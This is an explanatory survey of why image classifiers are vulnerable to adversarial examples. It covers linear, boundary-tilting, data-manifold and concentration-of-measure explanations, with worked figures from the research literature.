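# Why adversarial examples exist: geometric and computational explanations

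## What is puzzling about adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong despite having handled the original correctly. Researchers first demonstrated such inputs in 2013, on neural networks that recognise images, and most research on them still concerns images. Researchers now make adversarial examples routinely but still disagree about why they exist.

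The systems in question are mostly classifiers, which are functions that assign one of a fixed set of labels to every input. An input image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes such as cat and truck, have 3,072 of these numbers each, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Each picture is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions with different labels. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. An adversarial example lies very close to a correctly classified point, but on the wrong side of the boundary.

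Two measures of "close" are common. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 numbers by that amount gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, while two points picked at random in the same space are about 23 apart in ℓ2 distance.

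Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly, and moved each pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction would increase the network's error. That is the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists, reprints both pictures with the network's outputs, which were "panda" with 57.7% confidence for the original and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence for the altered version. The pictures look identical. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to networks behaving too much like linear functions, so that many tiny changes add up to a large one.

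Networks have improved a great deal since then, but the problem has persisted. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge today's networks "nowhere near as robust as human vision". They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly under all of them. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a perturbation they didn't try might still fool the network. One standard network in the study labelled 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was zero.

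Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it as it trains, recovers much of the lost accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed a catalogue of adversarially trained networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so an attacker can still overturn about one in five of its correct answers.

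Large commercial systems that write free-form descriptions of pictures have the same weakness. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. They made the altered images using openly available image encoders, without querying the target systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives the example of another panda, which three commercial models describe as a dog.

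### Rare errors, close to almost every input

Adversarial examples are puzzling because a good classifier rarely misclassifies inputs drawn at random, yet almost every input is very close to one that it misclassifies. Occasional mistakes alone would not be surprising, since every classifier makes some.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the "paradox of apparent stability" and measured it. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-way tasks, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a separate network for each. When an attack flipped an image's label, they recorded the ℓ2 length of the change. They then applied 2,000 random changes of the same length to the same image, and repeated this at two, five and ten times the length. Even at ten times the length, the random changes mostly failed to flip the label, although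 by then a person could hardly make out an aeroplane. Adding random noise to the training images left the networks about as vulnerable to attack and a good deal less accurate.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the puzzle. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is roughly flat. The shortest path across is then perpendicular to the boundary, and an attacker can find that direction by computing how the network's output responds to each pixel. A random direction in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1/55, so a random change ten times as long as the successful attack typically moves the image less than a fifth of the way to the boundary. Testing with random noise will therefore miss misclassified inputs very close to the original image.

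That explains why random noise fails, but not why the boundary is so near. Training is apparently not needed to put it there. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks with random weights, a design long standard for images when trained. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a single step along the gradient is very likely to flip the output. The step's ℓ2 length is roughly the input's length divided by √n, where n is the number of dimensions, so the step shrinks relative to the input as n grows.

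Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, put the puzzle into two numbers. Let E be the error set, meaning all the inputs that a classifier labels wrongly. The first number is the probability that an input x drawn at random from the data falls in E:

μ(E) = P[x ∈ E]

This is the ordinary error rate. The second is the average ℓ2 distance from a random input to the nearest member of E:

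d(E) = average of d(x, E)

For accurate networks, μ(E) and d(E) are both small. This is puzzling because one would expect errors that are hard to hit by chance to be far from most inputs.

### What counts as a wrong answer

The error set depends on which label is correct for an altered input, and researchers disagree about this. Here c(x) is the true label of an input x, h(x) is the label the classifier gives it, and x′ is the altered input.

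Under one definition, x′ is an adversarial example if h(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that h gives the altered input a label other than the original's true label. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition. A second definition requires h(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that h gives the altered input a label that is wrong for that input itself. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) uses the second definition, which is also the basis for the error set E.

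If the change is too small to alter the true class, c(x′) equals c(x) and the definitions agree. Otherwise they can disagree completely, as Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* for inputs that are strings of bits. In the simplest case their theorems cover, the true label of a string is its first bit, and the classifier outputs that bit, so it is always right. Flipping the first bit of any input changes the classifier's answer, as it should, but the new answer no longer matches the original label. Every input therefore has an adversarial example under the first definition, and it is only one bit away, the smallest possible change. Under the second definition this classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance, and Diochnos and colleagues assign it infinite robustness. Similarly, if someone repainted a picture of a panda until it really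 did show a gibbon, "gibbon" would be the correct answer, but the first definition would still count it as a failure.

The second definition is closer to what people mean by an error, but it is hard to use in experiments because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains, altered inputs usually come without labels of their own. Experimenters therefore compare the network's answer with the original label and keep the changes small enough that a person would still give that label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) includes this condition in its definition, counting a change as adversarial only if the true class stays the same. Some altered inputs, such as pure static, belong to no class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) excludes changes that lead outside the domain of proper inputs, because the classifier has no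 right answer to give there.

The choice of definition usually makes little difference in experiments with small changes. Theorems need more care, because nobody checks whether the altered input still belongs to its original class. A proof that the classifier gives a nearby point a different label may show only that two true classes lie close together.

### Why high dimensions make rare things near

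A classifier's errors can have probability zero and still lie arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A real number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so μ(E) is zero. Every real number also has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so d(E) is zero too. The example makes precise an early suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered through the input space much as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why a trained network would learn such a strange rule.

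In high dimensions no strange rule is necessary. Many high-dimensional distributions have a property called concentration of measure: almost all points lie close to any set that holds half the probability. The surface of a sphere of radius 1 is the cleanest case. Choose any set that covers half of the surface and expand it, which means adding every point within a distance ε of it. In n dimensions, the share of the sphere still left out is at most

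√(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.42%, so at least 99.5% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the chosen half, although opposite points on the sphere are 2 apart. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, by contrast, expanding a hemisphere by 0.1 leaves 45% of the surface uncovered. With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, the same expansion leaves less than one part in seven million uncovered.

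The reason is easiest to see for a half sphere. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so in 1,000 dimensions a typical coordinate is only about 0.03 in size. Suppose the half sphere contains the points whose first coordinate is zero or less. A point lies more than 0.1 away from it only if its first coordinate exceeds about 0.1, which is more than three times the typical size, and very few points have a first coordinate that large. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies in a thin band around any equator one picks.

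An isoperimetric inequality extends the bound above from half spheres to sets of any shape. Such a theorem gives the least amount by which a set of a given size must grow when expanded. The classical version states that, of all closed surfaces enclosing a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. Shafahi and colleagues use a version for sets on the sphere, which states that if a set covers at least half of the sphere, the set expanded by ε covers at least as much of the sphere as a half sphere expanded by ε. The bound therefore holds even if the set has a ragged outline or is broken into scattered pieces.

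An error set normally covers much less than half of the sphere, but a similar argument applies. Gilmer and colleagues note that, of all sets of a given size on the sphere, a round cap has the largest average distance from the other points. Yet even a cap that holds 1% of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions starts only about 0.07 of the radius above the equator, and nearly all the other points are near the equator. Several theorems about classifiers therefore hold whatever the error set's shape, provided that the data are spread out in roughly this way, which may not be true of images.

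### Four possible causes

Bubeck and colleagues asked why every known classification algorithm is vulnerable to adversarial examples, and proposed four possible explanations. A classifier is robust here if it stays correct on most inputs under every perturbation up to a given size.

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying one takes too much training data.
3. The data would be enough, but identifying a robust classifier from them takes too much computation.
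4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Only one of the four possibilities can hold for any given task, because each requires something the previous one rules out. Concentration of measure is the natural argument for the first. Bubeck and colleagues argue against it by pointing to human vision, since people seem to recognise images robustly and with few errors. They argue for the third by proving that some tasks are easy to learn but intractable to learn robustly, at least for a broad family of algorithms. Explanations based on flaws in trained networks, such as being too linear or placing the boundary too near the data, fit best under the fourth, because a better method could in principle remove the flaw.

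In 2018, the best defence Bubeck and colleagues knew of was less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of the order of 0.01. The best accuracy in Bunzel's catalogue is now 75.28%. Robust answers for the images that make up the difference must already have been possible and within reach of ordinary computation, so neither the first possibility nor the third can explain why the 2018 networks got them wrong.

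## Do they arise because the decision boundary runs too close to the data?

Since better training has removed some of the vulnerability, part of the cause must lie in how networks learn. The linear explanation is the oldest of this kind. Later explanations involve where the decision boundary runs and how close it comes to the data manifold, which is the thin, lower-dimensional region of input space near which real images lie.

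### The linear explanation

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each of n pixel values by at most ε. To push the total up as far as possible, the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. All the changes then push in the same direction. If m is the average size of a weight, the total shifts by

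ε · m · n

The limit ε doesn't depend on image size, but the shift grows with n. For an image of 150,528 numbers and ε = 0.007, the shift is about 1,050 times m, as much as turning 1,050 average pixel values from black to white. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect of the matched change "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights rather than to much stronger signals that don't.

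Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, come close because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. If so, an attack that treats the network as linear should work. They had used such an attack, the fast gradient sign method, to alter the panda, and they also tried it on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

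Tanay and Griffin accept that the attack works but reject the explanation. They point out that the attacker's shift grows with n, but so does the total. If pixels and weights keep their typical values, the shift stays the same relative to the total. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies n by about 50, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took a change with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, and the changes looked equally conspicuous. Shafahi and colleagues later proved a theorem about enlarged MNIST images that is consistent with this result.

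This objection is strongest for enlarged images, whose extra pixels mostly repeat the original ones. If the contributions of different pixels largely cancel, their total typically grows only as √n while the attacker's shift still grows as n, so the linear argument holds.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. The shortest way to change its classification is to turn the black half grey and then white, which a person would also see as a change of class. They concede that the problem is very artificial, but it shows that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

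Their remaining objection is that the change that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s looks different from the one that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda. The first is plainly visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The second was invisible and looked like noise, so an explanation of the first may not apply to it.

Later work has tested the linear explanation more directly. Many modern networks divide the input space into a huge number of pieces and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many pieces, more than lines in random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems a little strong, since neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. Salvatore and colleagues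 also mention that attacks work better when they take many small steps, recomputing the direction each time, than when they take a single large one. On a truly linear function, the extra steps would gain nothing.

### How a boundary can tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that a boundary can separate the data well and still run very close to them. If the data are dots on a sheet of paper, with cats on the left and dogs on the right, the decision boundary is a second sheet that cuts through the paper between them. The second sheet can stand upright or lean until it is nearly flat, and it sorts the dots the same way as long as it crosses the paper along the same line. But a nearly flat sheet passes just above or below many of the dots, so moving one of them a short distance off the paper is enough to take it across the boundary.

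They worked this out for flat boundaries, starting from the nearest-centroid classifier. This method averages the training images in each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. If the classes are images of 3s and 7s, an attacker who starts from the average 3 has to go halfway to the average 7 to cross the boundary.

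Any other flat boundary makes some angle δ with this one, which Tanay and Griffin call the deviation angle. If the boundary still passes midway between the averages, and these are a distance L apart, then each average lies at a distance of

(L/2) · cos δ

from the boundary. This is L/2 when δ is zero and approaches zero as δ approaches a right angle. Tanay and Griffin therefore use δ to measure adversarial strength: the larger the angle, the smaller the change an attacker needs.

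A large angle need not cost much accuracy if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. If the boundary tilts towards the low-variance direction from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂, the share of points whose label changes is

(1/π) · [arctan(0.001 · tan θ₂) − arctan(0.001 · tan θ₁)]

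where 0.001 is the square root of the ratio of the variances. Tilting from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9° to 81°, changes only 0.2% of the labels. Meanwhile a point one unit from the centre, in the high-variance direction, goes from 0.99 units away from the boundary to 0.16. Tilting further, to 99% of a right angle, would change about 2% of the labels and leave the point only 0.016 units away. If the data did not vary at all in the second direction, no tilt short of a right angle would change any label. So wherever the data have directions of very low variance, an accurate linear classifier has a nearly equally accurate counterpart with far stronger adversarial examples.

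This shows that a bad boundary can exist, but not why training would produce it. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new data. They tested this on the MNIST 3s and 7s with support vector machines, which find the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Stronger regularisation lets the method disregard more awkward training images to get a wider gap. The deviation angle was 0.048 of a right angle with the strongest regularisation and 0.92 with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. The boundary then tilted mainly along directions of low variance, and the changes needed to cross it began to look like faint noise.

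Tanay and Griffin use these results to sort the adversarial examples of linear classifiers into three types:

- Type 0 examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself. They involve large changes that a person can see and interpret.
- Type 1 examples affect boundaries that tilt no further than that of the most accurate linear classifier. The vulnerability can buy some accuracy.
- Type 2 examples affect boundaries that tilt further than that. Some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and less vulnerable, so the extra tilt brings no benefit.

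### Does the same thing happen in deep networks?

Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, and come from overfitting through some curved equivalent of tilting. Their evidence is that in both cases the change is barely visible and looks like noise. They did not measure tilt in a deep network, and they say that nobody knows whether regularisation can prevent it there.

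One of their own experiments also makes overfitting harder to diagnose, because a strongly tilted classifier performed well on new data. They rescaled the pixels before training so that each varied by the same amount, a routine step in machine learning. The best classifier then had a test error of 1.2%, slightly lower than without rescaling, yet its deviation angle was 0.95 of a right angle. Rescaling had magnified pixels at the edge of the image that hardly ever change, and the classifier gave them very large weights.

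Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, offer some evidence that neural networks' decision boundaries tilt. They conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. If so, the smallest change that fools an adversarially trained network should move an image towards real images of another class. They estimated each adversarial example's distance from the data manifold by measuring how well a generative model trained on the same images could reproduce it. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, adversarial examples against adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those against standard networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. They could observe the tilt directly only in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the standard network's boundary was tilted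 and adversarial training straightened it.

### Stepping off the data manifold

A network might also be vulnerable because training barely constrains its outputs off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trace the problem to codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold. A curve in a plane has codimension 1, so a point can leave it only to one side or the other, while a curve in a 501-dimensional space has codimension 500, so a point can leave it in 500 independent directions. A robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube extends in every dimension of the input space.

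Adversarial training is one way to cover the tube, since it teaches the network the right answer in a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls cover very little of it. For N training points on a k-dimensional manifold of volume V in n dimensions, the balls cover a share of at most the order of

(2π/(n−k))^(k/2) · ε^k · N / V

For any fixed number of training points, this bound shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. With n = 3,072 and k = 10, the first factor alone is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The bound would be fatal to adversarial training if networks behaved arbitrarily outside the balls, but they evidently do not, since adversarial training also makes them more robust on images they have never seen.

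Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then trained networks to separate two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. They sampled the circles densely, so the networks had ample data on the manifold. Robustness still fell steadily as the codimension rose. At every codimension, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, correctly labelled essentially all of the adversarial examples made against the networks. In a similar problem with two parallel planes, the nearest-neighbour classifier was perfectly robust with 450 training points, while an adversarially trained network was less robust with 6,498. High codimension gives an attacker more room, but whether the attacker can use it depends on the learning method.

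They also measured the direction of the adversarial changes and found nearly all of them within 20° of perpendicular to the circle. Only the results at low codimension provide much evidence that attacks lead off the manifold. In a plane, 88% of the changes were within 10° of perpendicular, compared with the 11% expected for random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but there almost every random direction is within 10° of perpendicular to a curve.

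Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples have to leave the manifold. They made a set of images whose manifold they knew exactly by shifting, stretching and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. When they attacked a network in the usual way, the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. In so many dimensions, however, a random change would do much the same.

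They then attacked the network by changing the settings that generate a letter instead of changing its pixels, so every altered image was still a proper letter. This also produced adversarial examples. The same method worked on handwritten characters, clothing and faces, where generative models approximated the unknown manifold. Typical changes removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the manifold in an experiment with two concentric spheres, which is also evidence against overfitting as an explanation.

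Leaving the manifold therefore can't explain every adversarial example. It may still explain most of those that attackers find in practice, because Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial examples on the manifold are much harder to obtain. They regard on-manifold examples as ordinary test errors, which become rarer with more training data. But robustness to the usual attacks did not depend on the amount of training data, which ranged from 250 to 40,000 images. This result is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis, because more data should have helped if those attacks exploited overfitting.

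### How much of the input space each class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues study the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class, not just its edge near the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cat, as the set of all inputs it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and adjust it step by step until the network's confidence passes 90%. They estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is 1 if the samples vary along a single direction and is the full number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them.

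| Inputs | Dimensions available | Perceptual manifold | Real images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet photographs, standard network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The network confidently classifies a vast number of images as cats, though they look like noise to people. If the cat region fills nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog must be close to it. The results were similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The set of images it matched to a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" had over 135,000 dimensions, and the set for a string of random letters had about as many. A second method gives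 only a lower bound on dimension. Its figures for the networks were much lower, but the bound of 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network still far exceeds the estimate of about 20 for real images.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds had higher robust accuracy, and their manifolds lay further from random starting images. Most samples from the manifolds looked like noise, even for robust networks. Some looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the most robust networks and for the classes whose manifolds had the fewest dimensions.

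The evidence that high dimension causes the vulnerability is weaker. Salvatore and colleagues show a causal link only in a toy model, where the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid placed at random in input space. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. In 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. For real networks, they report only correlations. They did not reduce the dimension directly to test whether robustness improved, and adversarial training could plausibly change both together.

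The measured dimension also depends partly on distance. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies in every direction, and stops changing once the network is confident. If the manifold is close to the starting noise, the samples remain almost pure noise and appear to fill nearly all the dimensions. A dimension of 3,060 may therefore partly reflect how easy the network is to fool.

### Crowded features and untrained networks

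Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features therefore overlap, and an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many others. In toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could show only that adversarial training lowered an indirect measure of superposition, and they acknowledge that there may be other causes.

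Networks are vulnerable even before training. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, used an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to any given input, but the proof gives no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step finds them in networks of fixed depth with smooth components. Their proof works because the gradient hardly changes over such a short step, which makes the network nearly linear there, much as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. Overfitting can't be the cause in a network that has seen no data. But an untrained network's answers are arbitrary, and these theorems don't show how far training moves the boundary away from real images.

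## Does high-dimensional geometry make them unavoidable for every classifier?

The theorems about untrained networks raise the broader possibility that the input space itself causes adversarial examples, so that no training method could help. Several theorems from 2018 seem to show this. They all use concentration of measure, and each depends on an assumption about the data.

### Two concentric spheres

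Gilmer and colleagues designed their two-spheres task so that they knew the data manifold exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million fresh points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then searched for errors by moving a test point in small steps that made the network less sure of the right answer, returning the point to its own sphere after each step so that its true label stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In versions of the task with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

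They also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. For a classifier with error rate μ(E) on the inner sphere, the largest possible average distance to an error is roughly

d(E) ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. An error rate of one in 10 million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles their distance.

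The network's 0.18 is a little below this limit, so its errors were somewhat closer than they had to be. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs and measured them while errors were still common enough to count. The distances were always close to the limit.

The bound does not constrain a perfect classifier, because there are no errors for a point to be near. A simple one for this task labels a point "outer" if its distance from the centre exceeds 1.15, and no change shorter than 0.15 can alter its answer. Training can also find a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues tried a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, which suits the task, and with 50 million training points it learned a rule with no errors. With one million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 weights were outside the correct range and it had adversarial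 examples. When they started the network from a perfect solution and kept training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, as training reduced the average loss but increased the worst-case loss.

### Any concentrated distribution

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to every distribution with concentration of measure. Let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie more than a distance b from any set with probability at least one half. In a concentrated distribution, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. The proof expands the set of misclassified points twice.

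1. Choose b₁ so that α(b₁) is smaller than the error rate. Expanding the error set by b₁ must then cover more than half of the probability. If it didn't, the points left out would hold at least half, and expanding them by b₁ would miss less probability than the error set holds. The expansion would therefore reach some error, and that error would lie within b₁ of a point supposedly further away.
2. The expanded set now holds more than half, so expanding it by a further b₂ covers all but α(b₂).

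On the same unit sphere in 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, the standard exponential bound gives b₁ ≈ 0.13, and another 0.13 brings 99% of points within reach of an error, for a total of about 0.26. An argument tailored to the sphere gives a total of only about 0.21. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept the less precise bound in exchange for a more general result.

Their theorem applies, for example, to inputs whose components are statistically independent, with distance measured as the number of components changed. If an input has 3,072 components and the classifier's error rate is 1%, changing 256 components is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. This result doesn't carry over to images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The theorem also doesn't apply to perfect classifiers, because its first step expands the set of errors and a perfect classifier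 has none.

### Bounds that include perfect classifiers

In two other theorems, any nearby change of label counts as a failure, so the theorems apply even to a classifier that is always right. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into a picture. The generator must also be smooth, meaning that moving the list by some distance moves the picture by at most L times that distance.

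Any classifier of pictures then also divides up the space of lists. In that space, an isoperimetric inequality for bell curves shows that a half space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows most slowly when expanded. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share that a change of length η can move to another label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled to a typical length of about √d and L is 1, the change is a fifth of a picture's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000. The generator could also have produced the altered pictures, so they stay on the data manifold. By similar reasoning, two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many adversarial examples.

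The bound applies to any classifier, including a person sorting pictures into cats and dogs. If a smooth generator made natural images from a very large number d of random numbers, tiny changes would flip human answers too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people need large changes to be fooled, natural images can't come from such a generator. A realistic one would need fewer random numbers or abrupt jumps, which could come from using a separate generator for each class. The researchers also note that their bound limits the length of a change but not its visibility.

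Shafahi and colleagues drop the generator and assume instead that no class is too tightly packed. Images are points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let U be the peak density of a class, relative to spreading it evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

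1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exponent here comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original theorem. Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U is 10. Changes of length 1 then affect at least 93% of images in any number of dimensions, including in the space of CIFAR-10, where random points are about 23 apart.

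The result is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. At the usual limit of 8/255, the same formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A better proof wouldn't help much, because a classifier that checks only whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey splits the cube in half, and a change of 8/255 can flip its answer for only about 6% of evenly spread points.

The density assumption is also easy to violate. Suppose a class evenly fills a smaller cube of side ½ in 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image. Its volume is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the whole, so U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 13.1. By comparison, two typical images of the class are only 5.7 apart, and opposite corners of the smaller cube are 14 apart. If this class has the dark half of every pixel's range and a second class has the bright half, a rule based on average brightness separates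 them perfectly, and a typical image is 7 away from the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They also consider letting a classifier answer "don't know" over most of the cube, though an attacker could then push images into that region.

### How close real networks come to the limits

Fawzi and colleagues estimated their bound for CIFAR-10 by training a generator with d = 100 on its images. They calculated that any classifier can be fooled on at least a quarter of images by changes of at most 0.10 of the image's length. In their tests, changes of about 0.0002 were enough to fool standard networks on a quarter of images, and changes of about 0.002 were enough for an adversarially trained one. A network could therefore be 50 times as robust as the best they tested without violating the bound. The true limit could be lower, since they suspect that their estimate of the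 generator's smoothness was too cautious. When they measured changes to the generator's random inputs instead, where smoothness plays no part, the limit was only four to six times what the networks achieved.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They looked for an error set that would contain 1% of the digits and stay as far as possible from the rest. They chose a half space along the direction in which the digits vary most, and its average distance from a digit was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. For an adversarially trained network the estimate was 5.0, although it misclassified twice as many unperturbed digits. So no theorem that holds for every classifier could explain the ordinary network's 1.3. On the spheres, by contrast, a classifier could move its errors much further away only by making fewer of them.

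In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) measured concentration in several image collections. For CIFAR-10, they searched for a half space that would contain at least 5% of the images and gain as few more as possible when expanded. The best one contained 5.2% of a separate set of test images, and expanding it by 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm raised that to only 6.3%. A classifier that misclassified exactly the images in the original half space would have a robust accuracy of 93.7%.

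A 2019 method had put the figure at about 82%, but it searched less effectively. On artificial data with an exact answer of 84.13%, the half-space method gave 84.18%, while the 2019 method found nothing useful. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of networks' vulnerability on these datasets. Their hypothetical classifier relies on knowing the true label of every image, and they note that it may be impossible to learn.

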